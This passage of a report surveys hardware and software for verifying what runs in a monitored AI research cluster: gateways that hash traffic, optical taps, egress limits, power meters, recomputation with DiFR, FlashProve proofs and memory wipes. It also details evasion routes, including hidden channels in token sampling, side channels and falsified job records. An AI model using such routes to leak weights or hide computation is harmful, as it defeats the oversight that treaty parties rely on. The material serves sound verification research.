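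The hashes travel to the verifier on their own optical fibre. A passive splitter on this fibre gives the prover a copy, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The prover also re-times the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is sending signals through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the prover did not alter the hashes on the way.

The verifier has a list of hashes and their arrival times, but no prompts, code or weights. The prover keeps the original data, and if the verifier later challenges a hash, the prover has to bring the matching data to the verification cluster. The prover fails the challenge if the data is missing or produces a different hash. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the volume of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false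 record.

The verifier might still try to guess the message behind a hash by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. The gateway's designers calculate that one specialised chip could identify meaningful text of up to about seven tokens (words or pieces of words) in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many packets. A research cluster would need the same precaution, because job numbers and test scores are also short and easy to guess.

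### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The design would be much simpler if both sides trusted one chip to do the recording, but MIRI's overview explains why they are unlikely to. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding circuitry or changing the layout, and that such sabotage is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but according to Cankaya, they failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

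This matters particularly for China because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Beijing could rely on a tracking or reporting feature in one of these chips only if it believed that Washington had not interfered with it. It would also have to worry that the feature was sending the United States more information than the agreement allowed. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. The overview assumes that rival governments will not expect commercial suppliers to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone the suppliers' own governments.

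The gateway uses glass optical splitters instead of a shared chip. The simplest kind of splitter is two optical fibres fused together so that part of the light goes down each. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Each side supplies processors that it trusts and uses splitters to observe the other side's. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. If the verifier's hashing processor sent out a piece of the prover's data, the prover would notice, because it calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic.

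Some trust remains necessary. Both sides have to inspect the optical parts and guard the cabling, and each needs at least one processor it considers safe. The verifier's device could also leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong hash, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. Cankaya leaves open the problem of how either side could securely raise an alarm when the processors disagree.

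### Signals that could still get out

The gateway can rewrite headers but not the content of a message. This leaves a much larger hidden channel in the output of language models, because a model chooses each token partly at random and a prover could influence the choices. Even if the verifier reran the work with the same random numbers, small numerical differences would let the prover hide about 0.1 bits per token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, at this rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

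That figure is for the worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the prover controls every answer. Exact recomputation could bring it close to zero. The other channels the designers consider are far smaller. For example, a prover that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* roughly estimates hidden traffic at 100 bits a second once the defences are working, and says the estimate still needs testing on real data-centre traffic. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 2,500 years to send, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take under 15 minutes, and the answer to "did the new method beat the old one?" is a single bit. The gateway's designers think trying to block single bits is probably futile, and they rely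 on other checks to detect the secret computation itself. A record of outside traffic is therefore good evidence that no large model has left the cluster, but much weaker evidence that nobody ran a forbidden experiment.

Traffic entering the cluster is even harder to control than traffic leaving it. People can write prompts and code however they like, so the design does not limit hidden messages in them. Someone could put instructions for an undeclared experiment inside an ordinary dataset, and the hash would show only that the dataset had arrived. Inspectors would have to find the instructions in the data or detect the chips carrying them out.

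Signals could also bypass the gateway as radio waves, small fluctuations on the power lines or heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes inexpensive enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. According to the system overview, radio and power lines have the highest capacity of these channels, and keeping hidden traffic below a few kilobits a second is far more realistic than eliminating it. The jamming method still needs a hardware demonstration.

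### Monitoring the links inside

Taps on the internal links would help to detect the computation itself, but these links carry far more data than the external ones. In Cankaya's example, a standard unit of 256 chips serving a language model at full capacity sends less than one gigabit a second to the outside world. The links that connect it to other units during training can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, which is too much to store.

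Cankaya proposes sampling the traffic at random. Installers would put a passive splitter on every link between the units, and an optical switch would connect one link at a time to a recorder, in an order the prover could not predict. Even if the recorder captured only a ten-thousandth of the traffic, the samples would be informative, because training exchanges huge arrays of numbers that are practically unique to each step. The prover would have to name the job and step that produced each sample, and a verifier could check the answer by recomputing that step.

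This only works for data that crosses a tapped link. Within many racks, the chips communicate over copper wires, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Cankaya expects copper taps to be expensive and at least a year away from manufacture, and they would require cooperation from the companies that make the networking chips. Google's largest groups contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run within a single group, without using the links between groups. Research is even easier to run without crossing a tapped link, because much of it needs no more than the eight chips in a single server.

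MIRI's overview therefore includes an optional check on the machines' memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that answers everything correctly has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so inspectors could do this between experiments but not during them. Amodo has run first experiments with the method. A cheating server could store the random data in a neighbour's memory, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

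None of these designs solves training across several sites. A run split between two sites would put the heaviest traffic on the outside links, where the island approach assumes there is little. The cables would also pass through unguarded places, and the verifier would need to know that the data was going only to the other monitored site. In principle, inspectors could require every hash recorded on departure from one site to match a hash recorded on arrival at the other, and could sample the traffic if there was too much to hash. A first research cluster can avoid the problem by staying on one site, and SL5's preference for moving bulk data on physical media is another reason to do so.

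### Egress limits

An egress limit is a much cruder protection than the gateway, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) and the limit is one megabit (10<sup>6</sup> bits) a second. A thief using the entire connection would need 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 93 days, to transfer them. A thief who used only 1 per cent of it to avoid attention would need about 25 years. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Anthropic includes such limits in the ASL-3 security measures that protect its own model weights.

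The limit also applies to every hidden channel in the connection, including undiscovered ones, because a prover cannot hide 40 megabits a second in a connection that carries one. But an intelligence service could wait 93 days, and smaller models could be sent out much sooner. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and could be sent out in a day and a half. The parties should therefore also cap the total volume over the life of an experiment and compare that volume with the results the prover has declared.

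A commercial service could not operate under a limit of one megabit a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips answering customers at full capacity sends out about 320,000 megabits a second, by the gateway designers' upper estimate. Researchers need far less. The limit allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 108 megabytes for each of a hundred researchers, which is plenty for code, logs, test scores and charts. They could work through a text terminal, although a single remote desktop with a moving picture might use up the whole connection. Datasets could still enter at full speed, because the limit applies only to outgoing data.

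Large results would be the inconvenient ones to handle. Researchers could not download a model's full weights, or the records of its internal activity that some safety research depends on and that can run to terabytes. They would have to analyze these inside the cluster with the tools installed there, and colleagues at other institutions would have to travel or apply for remote access. Anyone who needed to take a model out would have to use physical media and get the transfer approved. This would slow collaboration, but experiments could still run at full speed.

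Scher and Thiergart proposed a similar limit between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text prompts sent about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. An alarm set at one megabyte a second could therefore distinguish training from the other two tasks, except during a brief surge whenever a model was first loaded.

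They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work alone and only occasionally combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which would set off the alarm. A hard cap would have been less effective than the alarm against DiLoCo. At one megabyte a second, the ordinary run's data would take almost four months to cross, but DiLoCo's would take only a little over a day.

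The test used small models, and its monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the prover could easily falsify the readings. They also left open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights. A research cluster cannot ban training altogether, but it could use slow links to confine each experiment to the number of chips approved for it, which is a more modest and easier goal.

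### Measuring power

Power meters give the verifier a second record that does not depend on the network. Busy chips draw much more power than idle ones, so the energy a cluster uses puts a rough upper limit on how much computing it has done. If the declared jobs would be expected to use only half the metered energy, either something else ran or the prover has described those jobs wrongly. To hide a job, a prover would have to keep it out of both the traffic and power records, or find a false explanation that fitted both.

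Power readings may also indicate the type of work. MIRI's overview describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector distinguished training from inference and classified models by size. The inspector used readings of power, chip activity, memory, clock speed and temperature, so the result does not show that power readings alone would be enough. The November experiment used a narrower signal, supply current, but tested only one card. Neither method can determine what an experiment is for.

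How well a power meter can detect an experiment also depends on the size of the site. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, an eight-chip experiment draws about 11 kilowatts. That is a quarter of the power used by a 32-chip pilot, but only about 0.01 per cent of the power on a 100-megawatt site. A meter with an error of 1 per cent could miss 700 chips on the larger site, so a single meter for the building could not reliably detect small experiments. A large cluster would need meters on every rack or server, installed by the verifier or at least open to its inspection. The prover may object to very detailed readings, because readings that indicate a model's size to an inspector also reveal a commercial secret.

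### Costs and prototypes

Most of the cost figures are estimates for equipment that nobody has yet built in the form a treaty would need.

| Equipment | Stated cost or time | Source | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Gateway Device | A small team of engineers for a few months; parts cost less than labour | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Design, with a partial software simulation |
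| Disks for a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips | About €22.5 million, as an upper limit | The same | Estimate |
| Taps on the outside links of a 200,000-chip site | About $885,000 in materials, allowing for 100 times the expected traffic | Cankaya | Commercial parts exist |
| Random sampling of links between units | About $25,000 per 256-chip unit, or 0.2 per cent of its price | Cankaya | Design |
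| Defences against radio and other stray signals | Materials below 1 per cent of the cluster's cost | MIRI | Proposal |
| Software limits on traffic between servers | A couple of person-weeks | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Tested on four chips |

The gateway's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Its designers expect hardware to close the gap, and the individual parts have precedents. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch that can process 100 gigabits a second, but they assumed that one party would own and trust the device. MIRI's overview calls for a version with its logic wired into a reprogrammable chip, to make supply-chain attacks harder, and reports that no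 one has made one.

Simple taps are further along. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report prototypes by Amodo and a developer called Ulyssean. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* explores the design of a device that would fingerprint the copied traffic. The gateway's designers think their first demonstration could use one server running a model, one gateway and one verification server, with specialists in cyber and physical security trying to defeat it.

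## Checking that the declared computation is what ran

Once a gateway has recorded a cluster's traffic, the verifier holds hashes of that traffic and the prover holds the data itself. The prover still has to show that the declared jobs produced the data. It can let the verifier rerun some of the jobs, have the chips sign a statement about the software they loaded, or supply a mathematical proof of the calculation. Rerunning jobs currently suits a research cluster best, because it works on existing chips and neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

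### Rerunning a sample of the work

In MIRI's design, the prover keeps a manifest, a log that links ranges of hashes to jobs. An entry might record that one range contains a model's answer to a particular request. The prover also keeps the data and everything needed to repeat each job, including the weights, code, settings and random numbers.

The verifier picks hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to the verification cluster, which sits inside the prover's data centre but has no open connection to anything else. The prover brings in the matching data. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and compares the result with the recorded one. Screening software then looks for breaches of the rules. If no problems are found, the only information that leaves the cluster is a confirmation that those hashes passed.

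MIRI recommends at least three separate groups of machines, so that the prover, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. All the groups receive the same inputs, and no result leaves until their results match. The whole verification cluster might fit in three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than the main building. It needs extra protection because machines the verifier controls work directly on the prover's weights there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

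The small, simple devices that control the fast chips send them the inputs but not the result the prover claimed. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match with a result it never received, so it can pass the check only by doing the calculation correctly.

Missing data counts as a failed check, but a rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false description or a technical fault. MIRI warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a prover who could pass off cheating as a malfunction would have little to fear. The two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. MIRI considers this partly a political question and does not propose a procedure.

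The main cost is the extra computing. MIRI wants verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If three groups of machines each rerun every sampled job, a 10 per cent budget spent entirely on chips would be enough to check about 3 per cent of the work, and a 1 per cent budget about 0.3 per cent.

### Why identical runs differ

Chips round results to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, adding each 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a real cluster, the order depends on the chip model, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling at that moment.

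A language model generates its answer one token at a time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny rounding difference can change which one is selected, and every later token may change as a result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B was run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different outputs.

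One solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order. The results are then identical as long as the model, software and type of chip stay the same, so the verifier can require an exact match. This is attractive for a research cluster, where the two sides can agree on the hardware beforehand. But a verifier may want to rerun the work on another supplier's chips, and researchers often write new code that nobody has yet made repeatable.

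DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") is a method for cases where an exact match is impossible. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓ<sub>i</sub>. The software then adds a random number *g*<sub>i</sub>, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>

A verifier who knows the random seed can generate the same random numbers, so honest runs can differ only through small errors in the scores. The verifier feeds the recorded text into its own copy of the model, adds the random numbers to the scores, and measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total.

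For example, the verifier's totals might be 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 4.00 for "fish". If the record has "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "fish", the gap is 3.31, and something else is probably wrong. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set using honest runs on trusted machines.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They also tested whether the method could detect a provider that had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each, which makes the model cheaper to run but less accurate. With 300 tokens of output, the AUC was above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

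They also tried a wrong seed, a compressed working memory and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all of these reliably, even when the verifier used a different type of chip. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the temperature change was harder to detect because honest runs on A100 and H200 chips already differed. The results improved when both sides used H200s, which is a good reason to use the same chips in the main and verification clusters.

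A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens to reach the same AUC. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these fingerprints show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest prover could write any text, run the model over it and submit genuine fingerprints.

Checking an answer also takes less computing power than producing it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. This often gives three to five times the throughput of generating the text. At that speed, three groups of machines could each recheck 1 per cent of a cluster's inference using 0.6 to 1 per cent of its computing power in total.

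These tests covered faults and cost-cutting by commercial providers. A state could use the tolerance to hide messages in its choice of tokens, so a cluster meant for use between rivals should run repeatable software wherever it can, even if that makes it somewhat slower.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is false and the verifier checks *n* randomly chosen items, the chance of finding at least one false item is

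*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the work is false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on honest work. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the prover. In general, 95 per cent confidence requires about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of the work that is false. That means about 30 checks if a tenth of the work is false and about 3,000 if a thousandth is.

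Repetition also helps the verifier. A prover that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its work has only a 26 per cent chance of being caught by 300 checks, but if the verifier draws 300 new samples every month, the chance reaches 97 per cent within a year. MIRI relies on this effect. It expects that any cheating by a state that has signed an agreement would be secret, and secret cheating fails if it is caught once. Repetition helps less with research, because the prover may need only one successful experiment.

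The most important condition for the formula to hold is that the record is complete, because the verifier cannot draw a job that was never recorded, however many samples it takes. The prover must also commit to the record before it learns which items the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could falsify only the items that won't be checked.

The chance of detection also depends on how reliably each check identifies false work. If each check misses half of the false items it examines, the chance in the example above falls from 95 per cent to 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or 78 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if 1 per cent of honest items fail the check because of a technical fault, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. The verifier therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1 per cent, or a second test that can distinguish technical faults from fraud.

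The verifier should also weight its draws by the chip time each job used. If every job were equally likely to be drawn, the verifier would almost never draw the one training run in a log with a million chatbot answers. Even with this weighting, sampling is much more effective against small forbidden experiments in a small cluster. An experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the scale at which researchers developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis, needs about 700 chip-hours on H100s. In a 32-chip pilot, that is 3 per cent of a month's capacity, and 300 draws would almost certainly include a piece of it. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, it is 0.01 per cent, and 300 draws would include a piece of it only 3 per cent of the time.

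### Signed statements from the chips

Attestation takes far less computing than a rerun. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip at the factory. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes so that the prover cannot replay an old statement. The verifier then uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

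Modern processors and some AI chips already have a feature that can provide proof that nobody has tampered with the code running on them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article on the evidence that companies can offer to auditors, describes a scheme for using it that Anthropic published with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025. In the scheme, which Anthropic called "just a sketch", a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct.

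The verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which is difficult between rival states. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on proofs of inference, that the verifier must trust the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attackers who study its physical behaviour. Song adds that a scheme based on one company's confidential-computing chips does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

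The prover also has the machines in its own building, and researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today only on a limited scale and for low-sensitivity computations.

Even if the chip is trustworthy, its signed statement covers only the software that the machine measured, which in a research cluster is usually a general-purpose environment that can run any script. For the statement to be useful, that software would also have to log every script it runs, and somebody would have to check the software for ways around the log. Attestation is worth having as an inexpensive second check, particularly against dishonest staff at the prover, but a rival state should not depend on it.

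### Proofs that need no verification cluster

A cryptographic proof of inference would let the verifier check a computation without rerunning it. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model, and produces a file that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. The proof system turns the calculation into a set of equations and encodes the intermediate values so that one false value would change much of the encoded data, so a modest number of random spot checks is enough to expose the error. If the system is "zero-knowledge", the file reveals nothing about the weights.

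Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can then serve about 16 million requests before repeating this step.

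*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival to FlashProve from the company MoonMath.ai and compares the two systems. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it covers FlashProve's advantages, including smaller proofs and hidden weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
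| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one | 19 seconds on one core for 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing | 41 to 50 times its own inference engine |
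| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Source | Help Net Security | Solberg |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. Both are far lower than those of earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it batches requests.

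Sampling would reduce the overhead further. If the verifier demanded proofs for one request in a thousand, and chose which requests only after the prover had committed to its answers, an overhead of 94 times would fall to about 9 per cent. At one request in ten thousand, it would be below 1 per cent. The remaining obstacles have more to do with what the proofs cover than with overhead.

FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding errors in ordinary inference vary, so it can't be written as a fixed set of equations. Solberg reports that the whole-number model's first choice of token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Sable has the same problem, with a difference of 13.7 per cent. Even at 6.8 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would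 match the original throughout, if the differences were independent. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

A prover would therefore have to use the whole-number model for all the work it might need to prove. This may be acceptable, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a safety evaluation would then be evidence about the whole-number version, so the developer would have to deploy that version too.

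By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling and that it accepts a shortened reply as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, so about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and Solberg recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

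Song's FlashProve-Next, an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, leaves ordinary inference unchanged and proves only a random sample of its steps, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song chose this threshold because common ways of saving money, such as substituting a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering it to 10 per cent would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

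The 315 samples are three sets of 105, one for each pool the scheme draws from. Song wants the chance of accepting a bad answer to be no more than 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. If the prover had only one attempt, 40 samples would achieve this for a pool in which half the items were false. Each set is larger because the prover in this scheme derives the sample from its own data, so it could keep altering the data until the draw missed the false parts. The scheme allows for 2<sup>64</sup> such attempts. A treaty should require the verifier to supply the random numbers after the prover has committed to its data, which would remove this advantage.

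Errors in the software are a separate risk. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify the mathematics of the protocol, and wrote a slow reference program in Lean for checking proofs. The faster checking program has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. According to Infobae, the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could also leak information about the weights. MIRI's plan B is to replace the verification cluster with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. For now, these proofs suit short, high-value questions, such as whether the deployed model is the one evaluators tested.

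### Checking a training run

A verifier can also use recomputation to check training. The prover records the code, data order and random seeds, and regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the rest of the training state. The verifier chooses an interval between checkpoints, reruns the training from the checkpoint at its start and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. MIRI includes training steps in the work that the verification cluster would repeat, and one of its sample treaty rules would require developers to commit to every checkpoint and the data between them.

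Storage limits how finely the verifier can sample. Each checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters, including its full training state, takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill 100 terabytes. If the verifier reran 10 of the 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, it would repeat 1 per cent of the run but have only a 10 per cent chance of catching a prover who had falsified 1 per cent of the intervals. To rerun 300 intervals with the same amount of computing, it would need 30,000 shorter intervals and three petabytes of checkpoints. Repeatable software solves much of this problem, because the prover can record the hash of every checkpoint, keep one in a hundred, and recreate the others when the verifier asks for them.

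Without repeatable software, comparison is much less certain. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so small rounding errors accumulate and two correct runs of the same training diverge. If the verifier starts from the prover's checkpoint, errors accumulate over only one checkpoint interval, but the verifier must still decide how large a difference to accept as rounding error. DiFR doesn't directly help, because it compares generated tokens and a training step produces changed weights.

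A verification cluster can rerun part of a much larger training run if it has enough time. A step that takes 10 seconds on 10,000 chips uses 100,000 chip-seconds, which a rack of 72 similar chips could do in about 23 minutes if the model fitted in its memory. The prover would also have to make the calculation repeatable on far fewer chips, which is harder than repeating it on an identical machine.

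Cryptographic proofs of training are further off. FlashProve and Sable handle only inference, and most other published systems cover only inference or fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Training runs a model forwards and backwards many times, so proving a whole run would take too much computation even if the overhead were far lower than FlashProve's. Proving only randomly chosen steps may eventually be practical.

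### Accounting for every chip-hour

These checks cover only jobs that the prover has declared. To look for undeclared jobs, the verifier uses compute accounting, which compares the total chip-hours that the declared jobs should have used with what the cluster could have supplied.

A pilot of 32 chips supplies 23,040 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs explain 21,500 of them and known repairs and idle periods another 800, then 740 are unexplained. That is only about 3 per cent of the total, but it is enough for the experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> operations described above. To rule out such an experiment, the limit on unexplained time would have to be well below 3 per cent in a 32-chip cluster and below 0.01 per cent in a cluster of 10,000 chips. The second limit is unrealistic because machines break down and wait for work.

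The prover could also close the gap by exaggerating how long a job took, for example by listing a 90-hour job in the manifest as 100 hours. The verifier can detect this by timing its reruns on the same type of chip, so recomputation can check the amount of work as well as its content. It is harder to detect a program deliberately written to keep chips waiting so that another job can use them in between, though power readings may help.

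MIRI lists resource accounting among its defences against hidden work. It expects simple totals, such as overall training computation or the split between training and inference, to give too little information about whether a prover was following the rules. Accounting works best with a manifest detailed enough for the verifier to pick any hour on any server and ask what was running.

### Memory wipes

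A hidden project also has to keep its model, data and notes somewhere between sessions. An optional check in MIRI's design, the memory wipe, would destroy them by filling a machine with random data. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of one version of this check.

The machine generates the data from a short random seed that the verifier supplies, and calculates each piece by hashing several earlier ones. It then has one millisecond to answer each request for a randomly chosen piece. That is long enough to look the piece up, but a machine that had discarded it would have to recalculate it. Recalculating takes at least 65,536 hashes in Amodo's setup for ordinary memory, and the processor in the test could do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

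Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. It then measured the method's speed on a server with H200 chips and used the results to estimate that wiping the working memory of one GB200 server, a newer Nvidia design, would take 43 minutes. Wiping the server's 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full.

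A 43-minute wipe every week would use less than half a per cent of the cluster's time, while a 24-hour wipe would use 14 per cent. The obvious way to shorten the wipe is to build research servers without disks and keep all storage on separate machines, where inspectors can compare the files with the manifest. Amodo Design lists such layouts among its questions for future work. It is also looking into writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of each system at a time.

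The servers have to be wiped together, because data could otherwise move from one to another before the wipe. A strict enough time limit might prevent this. MIRI gives about 100 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 for fetching data from a neighbouring server over a fast network. Amodo's limit of one millisecond is at least 500 times as long as either, so it can rule out recalculating the data but not fetching it from a neighbour. Inspectors would have to disconnect the servers from each other during the wipe or wipe every connected server together.

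A wipe always leaves some memory intact, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry it out. Amodo Design thinks less than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) should remain, but it still has to minimise the space the GPU drivers take up and has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches. A gibibyte is too small for a leading model, but it could hold a model with about 500 million parameters or a complete description of a new algorithm. Wipes are therefore more useful against hidden training runs that last for weeks than against the theft of ideas.

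### From code to purpose

If all these methods worked, the verifier would know that the declared code had run and that little else had, but not what the code was for. Automated screening inside the verification cluster can help the verifier find out. No program can correctly answer every question about the behaviour of arbitrary code (Rice's theorem), so the practical approach is to restrict the code. For inference, the parties can approve a short list of models and programs, and the verifier only has to confirm that the prover used one of them. For research, they could approve a common training framework and let each experiment change only specified parts, such as the data or the learning rule. Reviewers would then have a few hundred new lines to read instead of an entire system.

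MIRI would also let the verifier re-examine the stored records of old jobs with newer screening software, so a prover who disguised an experiment would have to anticipate every tool the verifier might develop while the data remained in storage. This may deter cheating, but it cannot undo what a cheater has already learned. People therefore have to judge whether an experiment's purpose is acceptable, and they have to do so before it runs.

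### Research that a verifier can check today

Research is easiest to check when it uses open-weight models and no secret code, because the prover can give everything to the verifier, who can rerun the work on their own computers without a verification cluster. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that connects DiFR to vLLM, a widely used inference program, and have tried DiFR on outside companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. When the work involves secrets, more of the necessary equipment is still being designed or piloted.

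| Workload | What a verifier can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of an open-weight model | Rerun any or all of them, exactly or with DiFR | Little, if the prover records the seeds and settings |
| Tests of a secret model | Check a FlashProve proof for short texts and a whole-number version of a supported model | A verification cluster that is secure against states |
| Fine-tuning or training on one server | Rerun the whole job if the code is repeatable and not secret | Trials against a prover who is trying to cheat |
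| Reinforcement learning | Rerun samples of the model's answers and of the weight updates separately | A practical record of which version of the model gave each answer |
| Training across many servers | Rerun single steps, in principle | Repeatability on fewer chips, checkpoint storage and taps on internal links |
| Research by AI agents | Rerun the model's answers and each job that it started | Proof that data from outside tools was genuine, and a way to judge the purpose |

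In a first pilot, the verifier could rerun all the work instead of a sample. Repeating an eight-chip experiment takes another eight chips for the same length of time, so the verifier would need 32 chips of its own for a 32-chip pilot. This would double the computing bill, but the parties would learn how often honest reruns fail, which they need to know before setting a threshold for a larger cluster. If the work then moved to secret models, repeating all of it at the same speed would take 96 chips across the three groups of machines in MIRI's design.

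## Bringing the cluster online in stages

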